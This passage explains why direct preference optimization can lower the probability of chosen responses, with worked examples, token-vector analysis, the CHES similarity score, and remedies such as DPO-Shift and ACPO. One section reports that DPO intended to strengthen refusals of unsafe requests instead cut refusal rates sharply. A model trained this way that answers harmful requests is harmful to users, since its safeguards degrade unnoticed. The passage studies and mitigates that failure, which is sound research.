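Both policies raise the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one from 2 to 1 to 20 to 1. Policy A makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one five times less likely. Policy B makes the chosen response five times less likely and the rejected one fifty times less likely, and it gives a response outside the pair 95.8% of the time. Replacing DPO with IPO or SLiC doesn't help, because their losses are also equal for the two policies, at 1.70 for IPO and zero for SLiC.

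The RLHF objective would differ between the policies because its KL penalty covers every response. If each policy scales the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.14 for policy A and 0.23 for policy B. If policy B instead puts all the freed probability on one response whose probability was 0.001 before training, its KL divergence is 1.37. The DPO loss is 0.095 in all three cases.

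Policy B is optimal for a reward function that scores every response outside the pair 1.92 higher than the chosen response, and Policy A is optimal for one that scores them 0.88 lower. Both reward functions are consistent with the label, and a single pair provides no evidence about which one is right.

Tang and colleagues' analysis of small margins shows what remains of the drift penalty. Close to the start of training, any smooth loss in the family is approximately

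$$f(\beta m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 m^2$$

The middle term widens the margin because f′(0) is negative. The last term counteracts this and is the only one that keeps the policy near the reference model. But it penalizes the square of the margin, which stays at zero if both responses become ten times less likely. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty has a similar squared form, but averaged over responses from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

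### What limits the freedom

A policy's probabilities must still sum to 1, so if policies A and B had only three responses to choose from, one more comparison would distinguish them. Suppose a labeller also prefers the chosen response to the third one. The margin on this pair is 0.88 for policy A and −1.92 for policy B, so the DPO losses are 0.35 and 2.06, and training would move away from policy B.

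The margins within a group of compared responses determine how the policy splits probability among them, but not how much probability the group has in total or how the policy distributes the rest. If the comparisons link every possible response, the group's total must be one, so the margins determine the whole policy. This takes at least n − 1 comparisons for n responses, and every margin must have a definite value.

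Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a result of this kind for IPO. If the people or models that supply the comparisons can produce every response that the reference model can, exactly one policy minimizes the average loss over all those comparisons. In their proof, they write each probability in terms of an unnormalized score, as language models do. The loss is quadratic in these scores and curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same amount to all of them. That change doesn't affect the policy, because normalization removes it.

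Tang and colleagues take an example from this work. It has three responses, to which the reference model gives equal probability, and three pairs: the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third. IPO with β = 1 pushes each margin towards 1, but the third margin is the sum of the other two, so all three cannot equal 1. The loss is lowest when the margins are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, so the responses have probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. With DPO, the first response's probability keeps rising towards 100%, because each pair is always labeled the same way.

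Comparing every pair of responses is not always enough, because the policy must also be able to represent the resulting preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates this with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Its policy has one parameter and can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward from 1.00 to 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other pair, DPO made the first response the most likely and the second, which has the highest reward, the least likely. The average reward fell to 0.895. IPO also got the order wrong. A language model has billions of parameters, but not one for every response, so how often each pair appears may matter for language models too.

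Real datasets link only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, note that a prompt typically has just two. Even a ranking of four responses fixes at most three independent margins and leaves the four responses' combined probability free. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticizes both DPO and IPO for controlling the ratio between two probabilities but not each probability. It adds that the best policy is not unique when there are too few constraints, which is "almost always the case".

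Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an RLHF objective whose drift penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so the policy can do anything elsewhere without penalty. Solving this objective for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives exactly the same loss, because the constant that replaces β ln Z(x) cancels too. The loss on a dataset of pairs is therefore equally consistent with an objective that penalizes drift everywhere and with one that leaves nearly all of it unpenalized.

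Zhao and colleagues saw a mild form of drift when they trained a summarization model directly on human preference pairs. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. At the checkpoint that scored best, they averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model and 27 for the human-written summaries. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because the pairs contained responses from other models. Training on ranked samples from their own model converged reliably, though those summaries were also long, at about 38 words. A separate ranking model still ranked the directly trained model's summaries above the human-written ones 83% of the time, up from 45% for the SFT model.

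In a real model, the shared weights determine much of what the missing comparisons leave unspecified. Training starts at the reference model and changes the weights in small steps, and a step that affects one response also affects others with similar text. Of the policies that fit the pairs equally well, training produces the one these steps happen to reach.

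## Why the chosen response can lose probability

In 2024, several research groups found that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Razin and colleagues named this "likelihood displacement". They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even though training has lowered the preference loss. They also use the term when the chosen response in a single pair loses probability. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

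Policy B has the same loss as policy A but lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.20 to 0.04, which is an example of displacement. In the simplest setting, training never ends at a policy like B.

### A setting where the chosen response always gains

Suppose that training uses a single pair and that the policy has a separately adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With s for the logits, the log-probability of a response is

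$$\ln \pi(y) = s_y - \ln \sum_z e^{s_z}$$

Gradient descent raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's at the same speed g, and it leaves the other logits alone. The logarithm of the total then grows at the speed g(π(y⁺) − π(y⁻)), because each logit affects the total in proportion to its response's probability. Subtracting this from g gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \pi(y^+) = g\,(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-))$$

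The right-hand side is never negative, so the chosen response can't lose probability. In the earlier example, the chosen response starts at 0.20, the rejected one at 0.10 and all others together at 0.70. The chosen log-probability initially rises at 0.9g, the rejected one falls at 1.1g and the others fall at 0.1g. When the margin reaches 2.303, as in policies A and B, the three probabilities are 0.46, 0.02 and 0.51.

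This setting differs from real preference training, which uses many pairs, can include the same response in more than one of them, and trains a language model that has no separate logit for each response.

### The average change over the reference model's responses

If one draws responses from the reference model and averages the change in their log-probability, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

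The average is therefore negative as soon as training changes the policy. The responses that the reference model gives most often have the most weight in the average, and rarer responses can become more likely only if these common ones become less likely.

Rafailov and three other researchers used this identity in 2024 to explain likelihood displacement. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model. If that fine-tuning works perfectly, the chosen responses are a typical sample of the reference model's output, so their average log-probability has to fall as soon as preference training changes the policy.

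Fine-tuning doesn't make the reference model match the chosen responses perfectly, and a more general form of the identity accounts for this. If the chosen responses come from some distribution q, their average change in log-probability is KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π). The first term measures how badly the reference model imitates the chosen responses, and it is the largest average rise that training can achieve. If the reference model already imitates them closely, their average log-probability can rise only slightly but can fall a lot. This limit applies to the average over all the responses that q can produce. A dataset contains only a sample of them, and a policy can raise the probability of that sample beyond the limit by memorizing it.

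When both responses in each pair come from the reference model, displacement occurs if KL(π_ref‖π) exceeds half the average margin. The average change in log-probability across all chosen and rejected responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), and the average change for chosen responses is higher than this by half the average margin. In the earlier example, three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that a labeller always picks the higher reward from two random draws. The chosen responses then gain 0.08 in average log-probability under the best policy for β = 1 and lose 0.39 under the best policy for β = 0.5.

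At β = 0.5, that policy gives the response with the highest reward a probability of 0.80, up from 0.20, so the fall in the chosen responses' probability does not indicate a failure. Many of the chosen responses had been preferred only to an equally poor or worse one, and they lost probability to the best response. Displacement, as defined, can therefore occur even when a policy has learned exactly what the RLHF objective specifies.

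### Responses that win some comparisons and lose others

A response can be the chosen one in one pair and the rejected one in another. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss makes such a response more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. The change is larger when the gap between the actual and predicted shares is larger.

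At the start of training every margin is zero, so the policy predicts that each response will win half of its comparisons. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses and the developer turns the ranking into six pairs. The third-ranked response beats only the fourth, so it wins one comparison in three and its probability falls. The margin still widens in the pair where it is the chosen response, because the fourth-ranked response loses every comparison and its probability falls faster. The second-ranked response wins two comparisons in three, so its probability rises at first, but it will start to fall if the policy's predicted win rate for that response exceeds two thirds.

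The rule assumes that each response's score can change independently. It predicts no change for a response that appears in no pair, ignoring that probabilities must sum to one. Prompts typically have only two responses, so the chosen one wins its only comparison and the rule predicts that its score will rise.

Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely changed that of unrelated responses, as the rule predicts. But it also noticeably raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one, though that response was in no pair. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to the way an update for one response also changes the probability of responses with related meanings.

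### How a shared hidden state moves other responses

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its token vector. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Changing the hidden state generally changes the logits of all tokens.

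A model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors can show how the chosen response loses probability. Let the token vectors be No = (−1, 1), Never = (−2, 0) and Yes = (1, 1), and let the hidden state be (−1, 2). The logits are then 3 for No, 2 for Never and 1 for Yes. Suppose we train the model to prefer No over Never by changing only the hidden state. The gap between their logits grows fastest in the direction of the difference between their token vectors, (−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1). Each full step in the table adds this vector to the hidden state. The gap is also the difference in log-probability between No and Never.

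| Steps | Hidden state | P(No) | P(Never) | P(Yes) | Gap | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 2) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.693 |
| ¼ | (−0.75, 2.25) | 0.691 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 1.5 | 0.474 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 | 3 | 0.127 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.880 | 5 | 0.018 |

The loss falls at every step, but the policy ends up answering Yes. The logit of No stays at 3 because its token vector is perpendicular to the direction of movement. The logit of Never falls by 2 per step and that of Yes rises by 2. The probability of No rises a little at first, while Never is losing more probability than Yes is gaining. After a quarter of a step, Yes overtakes Never and the probability of No starts to fall, dropping below its starting value after half a step.

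Where the probability goes also depends on the rejected token. If the model learns to prefer No over Yes instead, the difference between the token vectors is (−2, 0). One step in that direction gives No a probability of 0.27, Never 0.73 and Yes less than 0.001. No again loses more than half of its probability, but this time to Never, which means nearly the same, so the displacement is benign.

### The general result for one-token responses

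Razin and colleagues derive the corresponding formulas for any vocabulary. They simplify the network by treating each hidden state as a parameter that training can adjust directly, and they consider very small training steps. Write W⁺ and W⁻ for the token vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, h for the hidden state, and W̄ for the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. For a single pair of one-token responses, their result is equivalent to

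$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \pi(y^+) = g\left[(W^+ - \bar{W}) \cdot (W^+ - W^-) + \|h\|^2\,(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-))\right]$$

The second term comes from training the token vectors. It equals the expression for separately adjustable logits times the squared length of the hidden state, and it is never negative. If the hidden state can't change, this is the only term, so the chosen token never loses probability. Razin and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier explanation by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who studied a model with a fixed hidden state. Ren and Sutherland suggested that pushing the rejected token down mostly benefits tokens that are already probable, at the chosen token's expense. In that model, the upward push on the chosen token outweighs this effect.

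The first term comes from moving the hidden state. It is negative when the step in the direction W⁺ − W⁻ raises the probability-weighted average logit by more than it raises the chosen token's logit. Razin and colleagues find that the term is lower when the chosen and rejected token vectors have a large dot product, which is their measure of similarity. It is also lower when probable tokens have vectors that point in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. These tokens also gain the most log-probability, because the log-probability of each token z other than the chosen and rejected ones changes in proportion to W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻), plus an amount that is the same for all of them.

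This explains how a token of opposite meaning can gain probability. Subtracting W⁻ removes much of what the two vectors have in common, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token. In the No and Never example, the difference has no component along the vector for No. For every model and token pair that Razin and colleagues tested, the part of W⁺ − W⁻ perpendicular to W⁺ was longer than the part along it.

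The example leaves out the second term, though, because it keeps the token vectors fixed. At the start, moving the hidden state contributes 0.31 to the bracket. If the token vectors trained at the same rate, they would contribute another 2.90, and No would keep gaining probability. The formula shows that the two effects can oppose each other, but only an experiment can show which is larger in a real network, where the hidden state depends on the weights of many layers.

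Training on one prompt also affects other prompts, because they share the same token vectors. A pair that raises the logit of Yes on one prompt raises it on every prompt whose hidden state has a positive dot product with the first prompt's. Razin and colleagues checked the prompts in one of their datasets and found that all of these dot products were positive. A chosen token can therefore lose probability because it is the rejected token for a different prompt. It can also lose probability because of a pair that doesn't contain it. If that pair raises the logit of Sure and lowers that of Never, and Sure is the more probable of the two on the current prompt, the softmax denominator grows and every other token's probability falls.

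### A similarity score for longer responses

The policy uses a different hidden state for each token in a response but the same token vectors throughout. When training lowers a token's logit at one position in the rejected response, it changes that token's vector, which also lowers the token's logit wherever the hidden state points in a similar direction, including in the chosen response. Raising the logits of tokens in the chosen response has the opposite effect.

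Razin and colleagues' theorem for long responses adds up these influences over all pairs of positions. Each dot product between two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the policy's predictions at the two positions. For three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues then set all of them to one, which leaves a simple quantity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

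$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the policy predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means the responses are more similar, and the theory then predicts more displacement. The score depends on the model as well as the text, and computing it takes only one pass of the model over the dataset.

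The score also depends heavily on the lengths of the responses. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a chosen response of a tokens and a rejected one of b tokens would have a score of a(b − a). With 100 tokens in the chosen response and 150 in the rejected one, the score would be 5,000, and with the lengths swapped it would be −7,500. Real hidden states differ, but over 99% of the dot products between them were positive for Llama-3-8B on one of the datasets, so longer rejected responses still tend to raise the score. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their high-scoring pairs. They also define a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens in the response, which would give zero in both examples above.

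### Training on one prompt with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs a complicated setting by running DPO on a single prompt with a one-token answer. They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over 1,000 prompts, each of which contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Then they picked one of these prompts at random, assigned it a chosen and a rejected token, and ran 100 steps of DPO. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training couldn't explain the results.

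The chosen token's probability dropped sharply at some point during training for every model. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer Yes over No, the largest drop between any two training steps was from 0.99 to 0.03 on average. The last column of the table instead gives the change from the start of training to step 100.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Chosen token at step 100, compared with the start |
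|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 higher |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Among the three largest gainers in only one of eight runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 higher |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 higher |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Not among the three largest gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 higher |

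In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more probable at step 100 than at the start, so these cases don't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement. The probability either rose steeply in the first few steps and then lost part of the gain, or dipped early and recovered.

The Llama-3-8B result for Yes over No is less bad than it looks, because most of the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. A language model treats "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a space in front as different tokens. By step 100, the probability of " yes" had risen by 0.69 and that of "yes" by 0.26.

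The result for OLMo-1B, trained to prefer No over Never, resembles the calculation with three tokens. By step 5, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the three largest gainers in all eight runs that the researchers kept. But by step 25, " no" with a space had gained 0.90, and the model was refusing again. This temporary catastrophic displacement could still matter in practice, because developers usually show the policy each pair only a few times and may stop that early.

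Displacement also occurred when IPO replaced DPO, even though IPO has a finite target margin. With IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and Yes again gained probability, but most of the other drops were much smaller than with DPO.

### Testing the score on real preference data

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score with the same three models on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO for one pass on each subset and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

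On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the theory for every model. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in subsets with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The researchers report similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. A group led by Arka Pal had proposed it as a sign of displacement. The other was the dot product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement. In nearly every subset ranked by these measures, the chosen responses gained log-probability on average, and the few losses were small.

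The comparison is good evidence that CHES picks out the pairs that cause displacement, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason. It used the version of the score that depends on length and did not include the difference in length alone among the alternatives, so length could account for part of the ranking. The version adjusted for length later identified harmful pairs in an experiment on refusals, which makes length unlikely to be the whole explanation.

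### How the earlier explanations fare

Earlier work by Fahim Tajwar's group attributed the chosen response's loss of probability to limited model capacity and the need to fit many pairs at once, and Pal's group attributed it to responses that contain many tokens but differ in only a few. The single-prompt experiments show that none of these conditions is necessary. A model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity to fit one pair of one-token answers, yet its chosen token still lost probability during training.

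Displacement doesn't require an SFT stage either. Razin and colleagues repeated the single-prompt experiments on models that had not gone through SFT, and the largest fall in the probability of Yes in Llama-3-8B was from 0.94 to 0.10. Rafailov's argument still gives a reason to expect displacement when the reference model imitates the chosen responses well.

Factors that aren't necessary for displacement can still increase it. Tajwar's group observed more displacement with more training pairs, and Razin and colleagues' analysis of shared token vectors gives a mechanism for this. Wording may also matter in special cases, since Pal's group produced displacement in controlled settings with pairs that differed by only a few edits. Such pairs are probably rare in general chat data, so edit distance's failure to predict displacement there is weak evidence about data such as sums in which one digit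 is wrong.

Similarity between the two responses is still a common explanation, but researchers mean different things by it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that displacement may come from pairs that are similar under some model-dependent measure, including pairs whose responses have nearly the same log-probability. Such a pair need not have a high CHES score, because two responses with nothing in common can have equal log-probabilities.

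### Displacement concentrated in a few tokens

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a response the probability loss occurs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop in each response was most commonly around −10.

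One such outlier can outweigh all the other tokens in the response. Suppose that 199 tokens of a 200-token response each gain 0.03 in log-probability and the other loses 10. The sum is about −4, so the response becomes about 56 times less likely even though nearly every token became more likely. Im and colleagues conclude that this is how DPO can improve a model's answers while lowering the probability of the chosen responses.

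They suspect that low-probability tokens cause the large changes. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so tokens that are unlikely under the policy can dominate an update. They propose that the underlying cause is that the DPO loss lacks the term Z(x) and therefore doesn't encourage the policy to keep the pair's total probability stable. This doesn't explain why training moves probability out of the pair instead of into it. Explaining that still requires an account of how updates to one response affect others, such as Razin and colleagues' theory.

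A loss of 10 in log-probability on one outlier token makes the policy about 22,000 times less likely to write that token at that point, so it will almost always write something else and continue from there. The replacement could be a synonym, or it could be "Sure" where the chosen response had "Sorry". The average log-probability of the chosen responses is the same in both cases, so a fall in it doesn't show which replacement the policy makes. Razin and colleagues' theory doesn't determine this for long responses either. They derive a formula for how the probability of any other response changes, but its coefficients can have either sign, and the paper leaves open which kinds of response tend to gain probability.

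## When the lost probability goes to harmful responses, and what prevents it

Developers have to sample responses from the trained model to find out whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, because the chosen responses' log-probability can fall by the same amount in both cases.

### How often displacement does harm

DPO's success is the best reason to think that displacement is usually benign. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to make models follow instructions better, and infer that displacement may often need no remedy when DPO is used for this purpose. Im and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for answer length, DPO raised the win rate from 18.8% to 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from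 18.2% to 23.7% for a Mistral model and from 4.5% to 9.0% for an OLMo model.

The same training made the models worse at other tasks. On seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning, the average score fell by 3.3 points for Llama, 2.8 for Mistral and 1.6 for OLMo. Mistral's score fell on all seven. Llama gained 4.7 and 6.4 points on two tests but lost between 4.2 and 9.6 on each of the other five. Displacement is a plausible cause, because Llama's average rose by 3.0 points when it was trained with a version of DPO that reduces displacement. Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model writes long answers such as worked mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil the result.

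Longer training can do more damage. Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the reference model's. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three. The two trends could share a cause, such as overfitting, so the experiment doesn't prove that displacement made the summaries worse.

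### Training a model to refuse unsafe requests

Razin and colleagues looked for harm where it is easy to recognise. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a separate judge model classified each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always chose a refusal over a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM chose between them. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

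After this training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The DPO loss went down as intended, but the chosen responses lost log-probability. Some prompts that had drawn two refusals before training now drew a harmful answer.

Developers often accept some loss of safety to make a model more helpful, but that wasn't the goal of this training. PairRM's preferences don't explain the result either, because picking the winner at random in same-type pairs led to a similar outcome.

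### Why two refusals in one pair cause harm

Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The label on such a pair shows which refusal is better, but not whether to refuse at all.

The simplest case is a pair whose refusals start with exactly the same words. Write a for this shared opening, and b⁺ and b⁻ for the remainder of the chosen and rejected responses. The difference between their log-probabilities is

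$$[\ln \pi(a) + \ln \pi(b^+ \mid a)] - [\ln \pi(a) + \ln \pi(b^- \mid a)] = \ln \pi(b^+ \mid a) - \ln \pi(b^- \mid a)$$

Both responses share the opening, so its probability cancels in the DPO loss for both the policy and the reference model. If the policy's probability of starting with "I can't help with that" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss on this pair stays the same. The opening largely decides whether the model refuses, but the loss doesn't directly raise or lower its probability. When the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, they usually differ from the first few words, so training directly raises the odds of refusing.

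The cancellation explains why the loss doesn't protect refusals, but not why they become rarer. Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to similarity between responses. Two refusals produce similar hidden states, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one, much as training a model to prefer No over Never can raise the probability of Yes. A response to an unsafe prompt either refuses or doesn't, so any probability that refusals lose goes to non-refusals.

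The length-normalized CHES score, which measures how similar the two responses' hidden states are, fits this account. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training the models on either kind of same-type pair alone lowered the probability of the chosen responses, and the refusal rate fell as it had with the full dataset. The drop in refusals after training on two non-refusals needs a further explanation, since these pairs contain no refusal that could lose probability. The models presumably moved to other harmful answers, but the experiment doesn't show why.

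### Changing the pairs

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies on the same two models. One was to run ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the displacement returned and the refusal rate fell again. The score doesn't use the refusal labels, so developers could also apply it to data that nobody has sorted into types.

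Another remedy kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. This stopped the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering did. The third remedy replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, which came from a variety of models. With these pairs, the chosen responses gained log-probability and the refusal rate didn't fall.

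The gold responses came from other models, while the harmful pairs came from the models being trained. Sampling pairs from the model itself therefore does not prevent harm if the two samples have nearly the same content. Because the researchers trained only for refusal, a higher refusal rate does not show whether the filtered models would still answer harmless questions.

Discarding 95% of the data is wasteful, and a cruder filter may not help. Chen and colleagues removed pairs whose responses had nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model, with a gap of at most 3, and ran DPO on the rest. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed, going from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 9.7% to 9.4% for a base version of Mistral-7B.

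They then used the discarded pairs in another method, ComPO, which makes many small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer. It checks whether each change raises the average log-probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones, then moves the weights towards the changes that pass and away from those that fail. A change that lowers both averages fails, even if it widens the margin. Adding this step raised the Llama model's win rate to 35.8% and the Mistral model's to 11.7%. Results on other tests were less consistent. For an instruction-tuned Mistral, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5%. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

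### Adding a term for the chosen response

Developers can also keep the pairs and change the loss so that it depends on more than the margin. Policies A and B from the earlier example are useful for testing such a loss, because both have a DPO loss of 0.095 at β = 1 even though A raises the chosen response's probability from 0.20 to 0.40 and B lowers it to 0.04.

The most direct change is the SFT term that Razin and colleagues tested:

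$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the new term. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.187 for policy A and 0.417 for policy B, so training now favours policy A. The term gives the chosen response an extra upward push of λ that doesn't fade as the margin grows. It also pushes up the probability of the opening words that two refusals share, which cancels out of the margin.

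Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and regularized preference optimization (RPO) both contain a term of this kind. DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Arka Pal's group, instead adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model.

An SFT term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response in full, even if that response was chosen only because the other was worse. Im and colleagues' results suggest that this can do a lot of harm. Trained with DPO plus an SFT term, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won only 4.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, down from 18.8% before preference training. Scoring responses by the policy's change in log-probability ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% after plain DPO. Random guessing would get 50%, so the training run may have been badly tuned.

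### Weighting the two responses unequally

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's score by a weight w slightly below 1. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores, each a log-probability relative to the reference model, their loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(s^+ - w s^-)\big), \qquad s^+ - w s^- = w(s^+ - s^-) + (1 - w)s^+$$

In the second equation, w = 0.95 makes the loss depend on 95% of the margin plus 5% of the chosen response's own score. Policy A's loss is then 0.103 and policy B's is 0.115, a small difference in the right direction. Yang and colleagues quote one UltraFeedback pair that has "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected response. Training on this pair with plain DPO changes nothing because the upward and downward pushes on the answer cancel, while DPO-Shift raises the answer's probability slightly.

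The term ln Z(x) cancels in the derivation of DPO, but not when the weights differ. DPO-Shift leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that Z(x) is 1.

Yang and colleagues compared one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. DPO-Shift lowers the probability of the rejected response less, so the chosen response ends up more probable than with DPO if lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one. This was true of 71% of the pairs they checked. For the same reason, the margin usually grows less, as it did for 82% of the pairs. Both effects are proportional to 1 − w, so a smaller weight w protects the chosen response better but slows the margin's growth more. Yang and colleagues also tried w = 1.05, which reverses both effects, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

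At w = 0.95, DPO-Shift produced almost the same margins as DPO but left the chosen responses much more probable. The model's perplexity on the chosen responses in new UltraFeedback pairs was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so the average token in a chosen response was about four times as probable under DPO-Shift.

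Answer quality did not improve to match. Yang and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Weight w on the rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

A weight of 0.5 keeps the chosen response most probable, but the model trained with it scores lowest of the preference-trained models in the table. The weights from 0.9 to 1 are hard to rank, because the benchmark has only 80 questions and the scores don't change steadily with w. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when w was close to 1. But the judge was given the dataset's chosen response as a reference answer and told to consider how close each answer came to it,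 which favours a method that keeps chosen responses probable.

A fixed weight treats every pair alike. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, instead adjust the weight during training according to how far the policy has already separated the two responses. With the scores multiplied by β as r⁺ and r⁻, the weight is

$$w = \frac{r^+ - \tau}{r^-}, \qquad \tau = 0.1 \times (\text{total tokens in the two responses})$$

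The researchers keep the weight w between 0.3 and 0.95 and treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient. The weight stays at 0.95 until the margin reaches the target τ. Beyond that, it shrinks and the loss pushes the rejected response down less.

Suppose each response has five tokens, so the target margin τ is 1, and the scores are r⁺ = 0.4 and r⁻ = −1.6. The margin is 2, which is above the target, so w is 0.375 and the adjusted margin r⁺ − wr⁻ is exactly 1. The loss pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.27 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.10, whereas DPO would apply 0.12 to both. If each response has 100 tokens, the target is 20. The loss has almost no effect by the time the margin reaches 20, so w stays at 0.95 for nearly all of the training that matters, and the method is almost the same as DPO-Shift.

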